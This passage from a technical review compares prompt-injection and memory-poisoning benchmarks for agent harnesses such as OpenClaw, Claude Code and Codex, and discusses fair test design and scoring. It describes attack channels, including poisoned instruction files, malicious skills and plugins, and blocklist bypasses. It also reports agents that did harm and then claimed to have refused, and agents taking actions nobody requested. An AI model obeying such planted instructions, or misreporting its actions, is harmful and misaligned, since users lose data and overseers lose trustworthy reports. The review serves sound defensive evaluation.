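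AutoRedClaw uses an adapter for each harness so that the same case can run on several of them. The adapter translates file locations, since the folder containing MEMORY.md varies by harness, and matches general abilities such as "read a file" to the harness's own tools. AutoRedClaw has adapters for seven harnesses: OpenClaw, Nanobot, NemoClaw, SeClaw, ZeroClaw, Codex and Claude Code.

### Results on RedClaw-Bench

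Li and colleagues built a fixed benchmark of 330 cases, RedClaw-Bench, from those that passed. It has 30 poisoning cases and 30 triggering cases for each of the five kinds of persistent state, plus 30 ordinary injections that take effect within one session. The table gives averages over four models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which also generated the cases.

| Harness | Poisoning ASR | Utility | Triggering ASR | Utility |
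|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 65.7% | 78.5% | 69.2% | 72.9% |
| Nanobot | 64.2% | 80.2% | 73.5% | 75.7% |
| NemoClaw (without Gemini) | 56.2% | 74.0% | 50.9% | 53.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 26.3% | 72.2% | 35.8% | 61.0% |
| SeClaw | 13.0% | 52.8% | 10.5% | 50.2% |

On the three models that NemoClaw could run, OpenClaw averaged 69.3% for poisoning and 68.2% for triggering, so NemoClaw lowered both rates, but most of the attacks still worked. SeClaw stopped far more attacks but completed only about half of the legitimate tasks. All these utility figures come from runs under attack. Without a clean run, readers can't tell whether an agent failed a task because of its settings or because the attack distracted it.

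Results also varied by file type. Averaged over the five harnesses in the table and every model except DeepSeek, SOUL.md was the easiest to poison, at 42.7%, and AGENTS.md was the most dangerous once poisoned, with a triggering ASR of 50.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that agents treat SOUL.md as less sensitive and give AGENTS.md more authority. But each file had its own 30 cases, so some of the difference may come from the attacks rather than the files. Placing the same instruction in each file would separate the two effects.

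Skills were the hardest to poison in most harnesses, because the agent has to find, download and install a whole package. In ZeroClaw with GPT-5.4, however, malicious skills succeeded in 46.7% of cases, compared with at most 6.7% for attacks on its text files. Testing only memory files would therefore have missed ZeroClaw's main weakness.

### Comparing the coding agents with OpenClaw

RedClaw-Bench allows two comparisons of the same model in different harnesses. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, poisoning succeeded in 62.0% of cases in OpenClaw and 26.7% in Claude Code, but utility was also lower in Claude Code (56.7%, compared with 76.0% in OpenClaw). With GPT-5.4, poisoning succeeded in 64.7% of cases in OpenClaw and 65.0% in Codex.

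These headline figures cover different sets of cases. OpenClaw was tested on 150 poisoning cases across all five kinds of persistent state, but the coding agents were tested only on the 60 that involved standing instructions (AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md) or skills. Readers can use the detailed results to recalculate OpenClaw's rates for those two kinds alone.

| Model and stage | OpenClaw ASR | Coding agent ASR | OpenClaw utility | Coding agent utility |
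|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, poisoning | 46.7% | Claude Code, 26.7% | 61.7% | 56.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5, triggering | 80.0% | Claude Code, 21.7% | 85.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4, poisoning | 55.0% | Codex, 65.0% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4, triggering | 51.7% | Codex, 65.0% | 65.0% | 81.7% |

For poisoning with Sonnet 4.5, comparing only matched cases shrinks the gap in ASR from 35 percentage points to 20, and the gap in utility from 19 points to 5, or three tasks out of 60. Most of the apparent loss of utility therefore came from comparing different cases. For triggering, the gap between matched cases is large on both measures.

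With GPT-5.4, the products no longer perform equally. Of the 60 poisoning attacks, six more succeeded against Codex than against OpenClaw. That difference could easily be chance, but the selection of attacks should have favoured Codex, because every attack had already worked on OpenClaw. The same selection may exaggerate Claude Code's advantage.

On the 30 ordinary injections, the ASR was 23.3% for Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. The difference is two attacks, and the products ran different models.

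Both models are now out of date. Wang and colleagues tested the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna on a different set of attacks, and each still had an ASR above 20%.

### Whether blocked approvals explain the lost utility

Li and colleagues say that each harness used its "official default settings", but they name no versions, permission modes or sandbox settings. For Claude Code, the default could be auto mode or, in unattended runs, Manual mode. Codex also has a different default for unattended runs. According to OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*, a scripted run uses a read-only sandbox unless the tester chooses another.

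The results show that neither Claude Code nor Codex ran in its strictest unattended default. Claude Code refuses file edits in Manual mode when nobody is there to answer permission requests, but the attacks changed CLAUDE.md in 13 of 30 cases. The attacks on Codex changed AGENTS.md in 23 of 30 cases, which a read-only sandbox would have prevented. Either the researchers chose looser settings or their software approved some requests.

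Blocked approvals could still explain part of Claude Code's lower utility. In `acceptEdits` mode, for example, Claude Code can edit project files unattended, but most shell commands and network requests are blocked unless the tester has allowed them. Poisoning a file would still be possible, but tasks that require submitting a web form or running a program would fail. Many of the harmful actions in the triggering cases would fail too, which would lower both ASR and utility, as happened with Claude Code.

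Two other explanations fit the same figures. The model may have noticed the malicious instruction and stopped work on the whole task. Where the text appeared may also have mattered, because Claude Code presents CLAUDE.md as a user message, while some of the other harnesses put such files in the higher-priority system prompt.

Testers could distinguish these explanations by counting refused requests, which Claude Code can list at the end of a scripted run. They should also run every task without the attack in the same permission mode. If utility is also low in those runs, the settings or the tasks are causing the problem.

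### Why AgentDojo no longer separates these products

For about two years, researchers commonly tested injection defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark whose tasks involve simulated email, banking, travel and Slack accounts. The original version has 97 tasks and 629 security cases. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that version 1.2.1 has 949 combinations of a user task and an attack.

Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had an attack success rate of 1% or less on AgentDojo. At 1%, about six of the original 629 attacks succeed. If two succeed against another product, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the benchmark can't rank the two products.

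A low score on AgentDojo is also weak evidence about other attacks. AgentDojo describes its attacks as "relatively simple", and they have been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train models against them. The agent acts through AgentDojo's own simulated tools, so Codex's sandbox or OpenClaw's persistent files have little or no effect on the result.

AgentDojo also has a flaw that affects its utility measurements. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a case in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text has replaced the bill's contents, so the agent can't complete the task even if it resists the attack. The benchmark remains useful for checking that a new defence stops simple attacks, but success on it is only a minimum requirement.

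### What DTap adds

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces AgentDojo's simple simulations with more than 50 working copies of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Salesforce, covering 14 fields of work, from coding to medicine. The benchmark has 2,806 legitimate tasks, 1,998 attacks through outside content or tools, and 1,878 attacks in which the user is the attacker. Each attack has its own check, which inspects the final state, for example to see whether money left an account.

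This method detects harm that a check of the agent's final message alone would miss. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with two developer toolkits, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Google's ADK, often performed a harmful action and then replied that they refused to do it. The researchers also gave the agents the malicious goals without any attack technique, and almost all the agents refused. The later successes therefore depended on the attack techniques, not on a willingness to follow any request.

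DTap also tests attacks that combine several channels. Against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, attacks through the environment alone succeeded in 19.7% of cases, and attacks combining a malicious skill with a malicious tool succeeded in 43.6%.

In Claude Code, poisoning succeeded in 26.7% of cases on RedClaw-Bench, almost the same as on DTap (25.2%). Li and colleagues present RedClaw-Bench as the harder test because its poisoning attack success rate with Sonnet 4.5 was 62.0%, compared with 25.2% on DTap. However, the 62.0% comes from OpenClaw, while the 25.2% matches the figure that Chen and colleagues report for Claude Code, so the comparison appears to change the harness as well as the benchmark.

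DTap connects agents to its services through MCP. Li and colleagues point out that OpenClaw and similar agents more often use services through a shell or browser, so DTap may not cover some of the ways these agents encounter hostile text.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

All three benchmarks use fixed attacks, so everyone can run the same cases, but the attacks don't adapt to the defence. A real attacker who fails can change the wording and try again.

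*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The ASR was above 90% for most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with agents. PromptArmor and MELON, which had done very well on AgentDojo, each let 35.4% of adaptive attacks succeed on personal-assistant tasks, compared with 50.0% for the undefended agent.

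A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove that a defence is strong. *RAISED* (2026) describes an attempt to test its defence with an automated attacker that revised its attacks according to a score. For most combinations of model and defence, the score stayed at zero, so the attacker couldn't tell which revisions were improvements. The paper therefore claims robustness only against fixed attacks. Before treating such a failure as evidence for a defence, a tester should show that the same attacker can defeat an undefended version of the product.

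The choice of model to write the attacks also affects the results. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the ASR was only 29% when OpenAI's model was used, because it often refused to write attacks, and at least 50% with DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude models. If a study uses a different attacking model for each product, a product could therefore appear more secure just because its attacking model refused more often.

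### Making adaptive tests fair

Running an attack tuned to one product unchanged on others tends to make the first product look worse than it is, because the attack exploits that product's particular weaknesses. DTap only partly avoided this problem. It refined each attack for up to ten rounds against the OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.1, and kept the attacks that worked. The final test did not include that combination, but it did include the same SDK with GPT-5.2. The attack success rate was 46.7% there and 35.6% on OpenClaw with the same model. Chen and colleagues credit OpenClaw's design for the lower rate, but some of the gap may exist because the attacks were not tuned to OpenClaw.

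One remedy is to tune a separate set of attacks to each product and run every set on all of them. Here is a hypothetical result:

| Attacks tuned to | ASR on Claude Code | ASR on Codex | ASR on OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Codex | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| OpenClaw | 20% | 20% | 50% |

A study that used only the first set would rank Claude Code as the least secure, and one that used only the second would rank Codex as the least secure. Claude Code and Codex are both at 40% when each product faces the attacks tuned to it, and OpenClaw is at 50%. Attacks tuned to other products give the same order, with averages of 20%, 20% and 30%. A product's results on its own set estimate the risk from a determined attacker, while its results on the other sets estimate the risk from attacks written for other products.

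Such a comparison requires the attacker to put equal effort into attacking each product. Zhang and colleagues' study of hostile pop-ups gave the attacker up to ten rounds against each defence. A fair test of coding agents would also keep the attacking model, the number of starting attempts, the information about the defence and the feedback after each failure the same for every product. Feedback is the hardest to equalise, because one product may explain why it blocked an action while another just stops. The tester can give the attacker only the feedback that every product provides, or allow everything a real attacker could see and report how this differed between products.

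The number of rounds an attacker is allowed can change how models rank. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested an adaptive attacker against three models guarding secrets. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all their secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer to do so. Claude would rank first in a test that stopped after ten rounds but tie with the other two in a much longer one. Testers should therefore publish the ASR at several points, such as after one, ten and 100 rounds.

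Held-out scenarios show whether a tuned attack works beyond the cases used to develop it. The tester divides the scenarios into two parts before tuning begins, lets the attacker practise on one, and calculates the final ASR on the other. Similar scenarios should stay in the same part, or the attacker will have practised on close copies of the test scenarios. The final ASR also has to come from new runs, because an attack chosen for one lucky success may not work again, as the repeat runs on OpenClaw showed.

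If time or money allows only one set of fixed attacks, the tester can draw equal numbers from sets tuned to each product. It is fairer to keep every case that passes the three trial runs, including attacks that fail on all the products, because keeping only the attacks that succeed on one product would bring back the bias in RedClaw-Bench. Some scenarios should also stay private until the study ends, so that vendors can't patch their products against the exact test cases.

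## Separating the effects of model, harness and defences

Two products can have different attack success rates (ASRs) because of their models, their harnesses, their defence settings or a particular combination of these. To find out which, a tester has to plan the comparisons before running any attacks.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, the tester runs every model in every harness, with each defence on and off, while keeping the attacks, legitimate tasks, machine and stand-in for the user the same. Comparing any two configurations that differ in only one respect then shows the effect of that difference.

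The smallest useful version has two models, A and B, and one defence in a single harness. If Y(A, off) is model A's ASR without the defence and Y(A, on) is its ASR with it, the defence's effect on model A is:

E(A) = Y(A, off) − Y(A, on)

The tester calculates E(B) in the same way. The main effect of the defence is the average of the two, (E(A) + E(B)) / 2. The interaction is the difference between them, E(A) − E(B). If the interaction is zero, the defence lowers both models' ASRs by the same number of percentage points, which equals the main effect. If the interaction is large, the main effect may be far from the defence's effect on either model.

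The number of configurations grows quickly. Three models, three harnesses and three defences that can each be on or off make 3 × 3 × 2³ = 72 configurations. Testing each configuration against 100 attacks takes 7,200 runs.

The tester also has to separate settings that change together by default, such as the models for OpenClaw's agent and its approval reviewer.

### SafeClawArena

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeClawArena, a benchmark of 406 attack tasks. The researchers ran all of them on five models in three platforms: OpenClaw 2026.3.12, NemoClaw 2026.3.11 and SeClaw 0.1.0, a version of OpenClaw with added defences. Each task started in a fresh container with fake credentials containing unique strings. For theft and leak tasks, a program searched nine kinds of output for those strings,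 so their scores didn't depend on a model's judgement.

| Model | OpenClaw ASR | NemoClaw ASR | SeClaw ASR | Fall from OpenClaw to SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% | 47.8 points |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% | 37.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% | 6.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% | 1.0 point |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% | 0.4 points |
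| Average | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% | 18.6 points |

Moving from OpenClaw to SeClaw lowered the attack success rate by about 48 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and about one point for Opus 4.6. The difference between those reductions, the interaction, is 46.8 points. The average reduction across the five models, the main effect, is 18.6 points, which isn't close to the result for any of them.

The ranking of the models also depends on the platform. GPT-5.4 had a much higher ASR than Gemini 3.1 Pro on OpenClaw but a much lower one on SeClaw. Two studies that each used only one of these platforms would have reached opposite conclusions about which model was safer.

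Chance can't explain an interaction this large. The variance of each ASR is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rate and n is 406. Adding the variances of the four rates, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 8 points. This treats all the runs as independent. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a simple difference takes about twice as many runs per configuration, because an interaction combines the noise of four rates instead of two.

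Whether a defence and a model appear to interact can also depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a relative reduction. A defence that halves every model's ASR cuts one model's from 60% to 30% and another's from 20% to 10%, a drop of 30 points for the first and 10 for the second. SeClaw's effect differed in relative terms too, cutting GPT-5.4's ASR by 69% of its original value and Opus 4.6's by only about 5%. Testers should report both the change in points and the relative change.

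### What SeClaw's results combine

In 20 of the 406 tasks, a skill came with a malicious plugin. These attacks succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whatever the model, because the plugin ran inside the Gateway without involving the model. They never succeeded on SeClaw, which doesn't load plugins that come with skills, so its users can't use harmless ones either.

Those 20 tasks account for 4.9 points of every model's drop. The next table excludes them for both platforms and uses counts calculated from the published percentages.

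| Model | Successes on OpenClaw (of 386) | Successes on SeClaw (of 386) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 263 | 89 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 253 | 120 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 217 | 212 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 202 |

Excluding the plugin tasks, SeClaw still greatly reduced successful attacks against both GPT models. It made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Flash, and more attacks succeeded against the other two models, though those increases could be due to chance. Even this comparison slightly favours SeClaw, because six other attacks tried to change settings that don't exist in SeClaw.

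Niu and colleagues' results by attack type suggest that large changes cancelled out for Opus 4.6. The researchers instead describe the model as already near a "security floor", with little left for a defence to improve.

| Attack type, Claude Opus 4.6 | Tasks | Successes on OpenClaw | Successes on SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 100 | 54 | 18 |
| Persistent state | 60 | 6 | 19 |
| Credential leaks | 146 | 12 | 25 |
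| Indirect prompt injection | 100 | 17 | 23 |
| All | 406 | 89 | 85 |

SeClaw stopped 36 more skill attacks, 20 of them by not loading plugins, but 32 more attacks of the other types succeeded against it. The totals are therefore nearly identical, but a user who never installs skills could be worse off with SeClaw and this model.

Niu and colleagues suggest one reason why the effect varies by model. On OpenClaw, an agent writes a notification as free text and can leave out a password. SeClaw requires a structured tool call with a field for the message body. GPT-5.4 had been leaking credentials in free text, so it benefited from the switch to SeClaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been removing credentials from free text, but on SeClaw it put the real values in the required field. The researchers didn't test this explanation by changing only the message format.

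SafeClawArena varies the model and the platform in a crossed test, but it doesn't switch SeClaw's defences off one at a time. SeClaw partly implements eight of the eleven defences the paper lists, clears the context between tasks and receives tasks through a command line instead of the Gateway's web interface. The paper credits SeClaw's memory protection with a fall of about one point on the attacks it targets, and its input filter with a fall of six. But all of SeClaw's defences were on at once, so these figures compare the platforms on certain attacks and don't isolate the effect of any one defence.

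Nor does it measure utility. On RedClaw-Bench, SeClaw completed only about half of the legitimate tasks.

NemoClaw's average attack success rate (ASR) was only 1.8 percentage points below OpenClaw's. The paper describes NemoClaw's main addition as separate user accounts for the Gateway and the tools, while NVIDIA also lists limits on file access and network connections. The benchmark simulates Google's services on the local machine, so a network policy would have had little chance to block leaks through them. The small difference is therefore weak evidence about how well NemoClaw's network protection works.

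The same work also appears as *SafeClawBench* in a listing for ICML, a machine-learning conference, and on a SafeRL-Lab repository page. The ICML listing has 436 tasks and reports a fall from 69% to 22% for GPT-5.4 and a floor near 20% for Opus 4.6. The repository page has 456 tasks and reports a fall from 70.0% to 23.9% for GPT-5.4. Both spell SeClaw as "SecLaw". All three versions show the same pattern, but they are not independent studies.

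### Six models with and without an approval layer

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) kept the harness fixed and varied the model and one defence. The researchers ran 47 scenarios on OpenClaw with six models, first without extra protection and then with an approval layer they had built. The layer compares each tool call with lists of safe operations and risky patterns, and holds risky calls for human approval. The defence rate is the share of scenarios blocked.

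| Model | Defence rate without the layer | Newly blocked with the layer | Reported rate with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 4 of the remaining 8 | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 2 of 15 | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 8 of 24 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 2 of 34 | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 1 of 36 | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 1 of 39 | 19.1% |

Changing the model moved the defence rate by up to 66 points, while adding the layer moved it by at most 17. The layer's effect also appears to depend on the model, which is surprising because a layer based on fixed patterns should treat the same command alike whichever model wrote it. With the layer added, eight scenarios were newly blocked for GPT-5.3 Codex but only one for DeepSeek. Without the layer, DeepSeek had failed to block 39 of the 47 scenarios, probably including most of those eight. The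 models may have written different commands, or GPT-5.3 Codex may have refused some requests itself in the run with the layer.

The scoring method can't rule out the second explanation. Shan and colleagues add new blocks to the original rate but don't subtract attacks that the agent blocked the first time and allowed the second, so the reported rate can never fall. If an agent randomly blocks each of ten of the 47 scenarios half the time, it would block about five in the first run and about 2.5 of the other five in the second. A layer that did nothing would then appear to add about 5 percentage points. A tester can avoid this by running each setting several times and comparing the full rates.

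Most of the scenarios are direct requests to run a suspicious command, some as mild as showing the current user's name. Only one scenario is an indirect injection. The defence rate therefore mostly measures how readily an agent refuses its own user. The researchers tested only the layer's strictest policy. They left tests with real human approvers, and measurement of the effect on utility, to future work.

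### Six OpenClaw variants

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and five products based on it: AutoClaw, QClaw, KimiClaw, MaxClaw and ArkClaw. The 205 test cases covered 13 categories, from gathering information about a system to destroying data. The overall attack success rate ranged from 16.0% for MaxClaw to 54.9% for QClaw.

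These figures don't show how the harnesses rank, because most of the products ran different models. For example, QClaw used Claude Sonnet 4, while AutoClaw used GLM-4.6V. The operating system may also have varied, since the examples for AutoClaw are Windows commands and those for several other products are Linux commands. In many test cases, an ordinary administrative command, such as listing network connections, also counts as a successful attack.

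Two comparisons in the paper hold either the harness or the model fixed.

| Harness | GPT-5.4 mini | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 40 of 205 (19.5%) | 50 of 205 (24.4%) |
| KimiClaw | Not reported | 84 of 205 (41.0%) |

Changing the model in OpenClaw raised the ASR by 4.9 points, and moving Kimi K2.5 from OpenClaw to KimiClaw raised it by 16.6 points. The paper attributes the second increase to KimiClaw's tools and its looser control over them. But KimiClaw can also run in the cloud and has its own message filter, so the change of harness involves several differences.

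The interaction cannot be calculated because one cell is empty. If the effects were additive, GPT-5.4 mini in KimiClaw would have an ASR of about 36%, but such predictions can be far off. In SafeClawArena, predicting GPT-5.4's ASR on SeClaw from the other three cells, with Opus 4.6 as the second model, gives 68.7%, while the actual figure is 21.9%.

Wang, Gao and colleagues also conclude that an agent is riskier than its model alone. They present no results for the models alone, so their data are not enough to test that claim.

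### Codex and Claude Code with their makers' models

Most comparisons of Codex and Claude Code test only two configurations, Codex with an OpenAI model and Claude Code with an Anthropic one, which differ in model, harness and defences. Suppose the attack success rate is 40% for Codex and 20% for Claude Code. The 20-point gap could come entirely from the models or entirely from the harnesses. Claude Code's harness could even raise the rate by 10 points relative to Codex's while its model lowers it by 30. Running more attacks would give a more precise estimate of the gap but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

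A tester can better isolate the model's effect by running older and newer models from one maker in the same harness version. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. The rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost equal, at 20.8% and 20.0%. If the harness and settings stayed the same, the models account for these changes. The comparison still doesn't show how much of the gap between Codex and Claude Code comes from their harnesses.

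A shared third harness, such as OpenClaw, helps more. The tester runs each maker's model in its own product and in OpenClaw, then splits the gap between the products into three parts:

Codex with GPT − Claude Code with Claude
= (Codex with GPT − OpenClaw with GPT)
+ (OpenClaw with GPT − OpenClaw with Claude)
+ (OpenClaw with Claude − Claude Code with Claude)

The middle line compares the models, and the other two compare harnesses with the model held fixed. AutoRedClaw includes same-model pairs of this kind, which on matched poisoning cases split a 38.3-point gap into 8.3 points for the models and 30 for the harnesses. However, the 8.3 points are the difference between the models in OpenClaw, and that difference could be larger, smaller or reversed in Codex or Claude Code. The tester also has to check that OpenClaw used its own harness, since it can hand the work to Codex or Claude Code.

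A coding agent can also run another company's model. Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, which measures how well agents solve security tasks, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 44.7% in Claude Code and 47% in Google's Gemini CLI. Those scores measure skill, not resistance to attack, but a tester could use the same approach to measure resistance. The tester would need to check which defences are active, because Claude Code starts in Manual mode if the model doesn't support auto mode. A harness may also work less well with a model it wasn't designed for.

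Rashidi summarises a study of overeager actions that comes closer to a crossed design. It covered four agent products, including Claude Code and Codex, and six models in about 7,500 runs of 500 scenarios. The design was incomplete, since running every scenario once in all 24 combinations would take 12,000 runs. Claude Code and Codex took unrequested actions more often than OpenHands, an agent that asks before continuing. When the researchers removed a sentence from the task stating what the user had authorised, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. A crossed test therefore has to use the same prompts in every configuration.

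### Switching off one defence at a time

Testers can study a product's defences even if they can't change its model. The method that needs the fewest tests is to start with every defence on and switch off one at a time. With three defences, this takes four configurations instead of the eight needed to cover every combination. But this method can make overlapping defences look almost useless, as these hypothetical results show.

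| Sandbox | Approval reviewer | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1% |
| Off | On | 4% |
| On | Off | 4% |
| Off | Off | 40% |

Switching off either defence alone raises the ASR by only 3 points, because the other still stops most of the attacks, but switching off both raises it by 39 points. A tester who skipped the last row might conclude that neither defence mattered much, which is another reason to include the baseline without product defences.

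The table also shows whether the defences fail on the same attacks. Each defence alone lets through a tenth of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If their failures were independent, the two together would let through a hundredth, and the ASR would be 0.4%. An ASR of 1% suggests that they tend to miss the same attacks, if there are enough runs to distinguish the two rates.

The products don't always allow all four combinations. In Codex, switching off the sandbox removes most of the requests that Auto-review would examine, so a tester can't measure the reviewer alone this way. Replaying recorded actions to the reviewer would measure its accuracy, but wouldn't show how the agent responds to a refusal.

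In Claude Code, a tester can run auto mode and `bypassPermissions` each with the sandbox on and off, using strict sandbox mode when it is on. But sandboxed commands may skip auto mode's classifier, so turning on the sandbox can also reduce how much the classifier checks. In OpenClaw, sandboxing every session leaves the reviewer little to examine. For all three products, testers should log how many actions each defence received and how many it blocked.

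### Isolation and access control on one benchmark

Few researchers have compared different kinds of defence in this way. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers on the security of the software and systems that agents act through. Five propose or evaluate isolation, such as sandboxes, and six propose access control, which decides what an agent may do. None of the eleven compares its defence with the other kind on a shared benchmark.

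In one access-control paper, a strict policy reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%. In one isolation paper, a sandbox intercepted every high-risk command in the paper's own tests. Because the attacks were different, these results don't show which defence is better or whether using both would protect an agent more than using one.

Rashidi proposes running examples of both kinds on an existing benchmark. Candidates include SandboxEscapeBench, which gives agents containers with deliberately introduced weaknesses, and RedCode, which has more than 4,000 tests of risky code. Testing with each defence alone, with both and with neither would show how much the defences overlap. The tester would also have to add legitimate tasks to measure utility.

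The choice of attacks also matters. One study in the survey examined 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands and found that 69.0% to 98.6% of them could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. None of the isolation or access-control papers retested its defence against those bypasses. Rashidi's search followed citations and wasn't exhaustive, so it may have missed direct comparisons.

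## Scoring attacks, attempts and lost usefulness

After the runs, the tester has logs and the final state of each machine. To score these, the tester decides which events count as a successful attack, how many attempts the attacker gets, and how to count the legitimate work that the defences prevented. Each decision can change the result for the same product by a factor of several.

### What counts as success

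Suppose a web page tells an agent to send a password file to an outside server. A tester could count the attack as successful at different points.

| The attack counts when the agent | What this measure gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Repeats or accepts the instruction in its reply | Can count an agent that quotes the text to warn the user, and misses one that obeys silently |
| Requests a harmful tool call | Counts calls that a reviewer or sandbox then stops |
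| Causes damage, such as the file reaching the server | Misses attempts that failed by luck, perhaps because the test machine lacked a program |

The choice of what to count also determines which defences can improve the score. A sandbox acts after the model has requested an action, so it can't lower a rate based on replies or requests. If Laboratories A and B in the first section's example had counted attempts to send the file, both would have reported 40%, even though only Laboratory B lost the file.

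Damage is the best main measure for comparing whole products, because it is what the user suffers. The earlier stages help explain the result.

### Three measures in SafeClawBench

*SafeClawBench*, by Tian, Zheng and colleagues, shows how far these measures can differ. It is separate from SafeClawArena, although one listing of SafeClawArena uses the same name. SafeClawBench has 600 tasks, 100 for each of six kinds of attack: direct injection, indirect injection, hostile tool results, planted memories, extraction of protected information, and ambiguous requests that invite an unsafe guess.

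The researchers ran five models and scored them in three ways:

- **Text.** The prompt describes the tools, but the model can't call them. A second model, GPT-5.4, judges whether the reply accepts the attacker's goal.
- **Evidence.** The researchers check each failed reply for something specific, such as a leaked secret or a commitment to an unsafe action.
- **Sandbox.** In a separate run, the model has working tools for files, email, databases, memory, web pages and code. A program checks whether it caused harm.

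All four defence settings consist only of text in the system prompt. None limits what a tool can do, so the results don't show how well sandboxes or approval rules work. Each rate below covers 3,000 runs.

| Setting | What the prompt adds | Text failures | Failures with evidence | Sandbox harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | Nothing | 28.0% | 16.8% | 4.1% |
| B2/Sandwich | A short reminder, before and after the user's content, of which instructions take priority | 14.8% | 5.9% | 2.5% |
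| D3 | Layered rules on priority, memory, protected data and tool use | 9.1% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| D4/LongPolicy | A much longer set of such rules | 9.2% | 5.3% | 2.4% |

D3 and D4 are almost tied on the text check. D3 looks better on the evidence measure, while D4 had five fewer cases of sandbox harm, a difference that could easily be chance. The gaps between models also depend on the measure. Without added rules, GPT-5.5 failed the text check on 23.8% of tasks and GLM-5.1 on 27.5%, but evidence of harm appeared in 6.7% and 20.0%, respectively.

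Across all four settings, the sandbox runs produced 347 cases of harm. In 291 of these, the same model had passed the text check on the same task in the same setting.

| | Sandbox harm | No sandbox harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the text check | 56 | 1,778 | 1,834 |
| Passed the text check | 291 | 9,875 | 10,166 |
| Total | 347 | 11,653 | 12,000 |

The judge never assessed the sandbox runs, which used separate model calls with different prompts and tools, so the results don't show that it missed 84% of the harm. Also, 84.7% of all replies passed the text check, so about that share of the harm would fall among them even if the text and sandbox results were unrelated.

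In the table, harm occurred in 3.1% of the cases that failed the text check and 2.9% of those that passed, so the text result and actual harm appear nearly unrelated. A text score is therefore a poor substitute for a test with working tools, at least in these pooled results. To measure how much harm a judge misses, a tester would have to give the judge transcripts of the runs in which the harm occurred.

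### From one attempt to many

The ASR also depends on how often the attacker can try, just as repeated approval requests make at least one approval more likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, contain figures that can test this formula. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives results on an indirect prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. The benchmark builds on a public contest described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose team included staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes.

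The card also covers screen-based tasks, where Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. VentureBeat reports earlier screen-based results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model and test | ASR per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
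| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, screen-based tasks | 0.54% | 200 | 66.1% | 7.1% |
| Opus 4.6, screen-based tasks | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula's predictions are too high in every row. Rounding doesn't explain the gap in the first row, because even a true rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give a prediction of 2.2%.

The main reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. All of Shade's successes against Opus 5 on screen-based tasks came from one of the 14 scenarios. The overall rate of 0.54% corresponds to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, so roughly 7.5% of the attempts in that scenario worked. After 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker had broken 7.1% of the scenarios.

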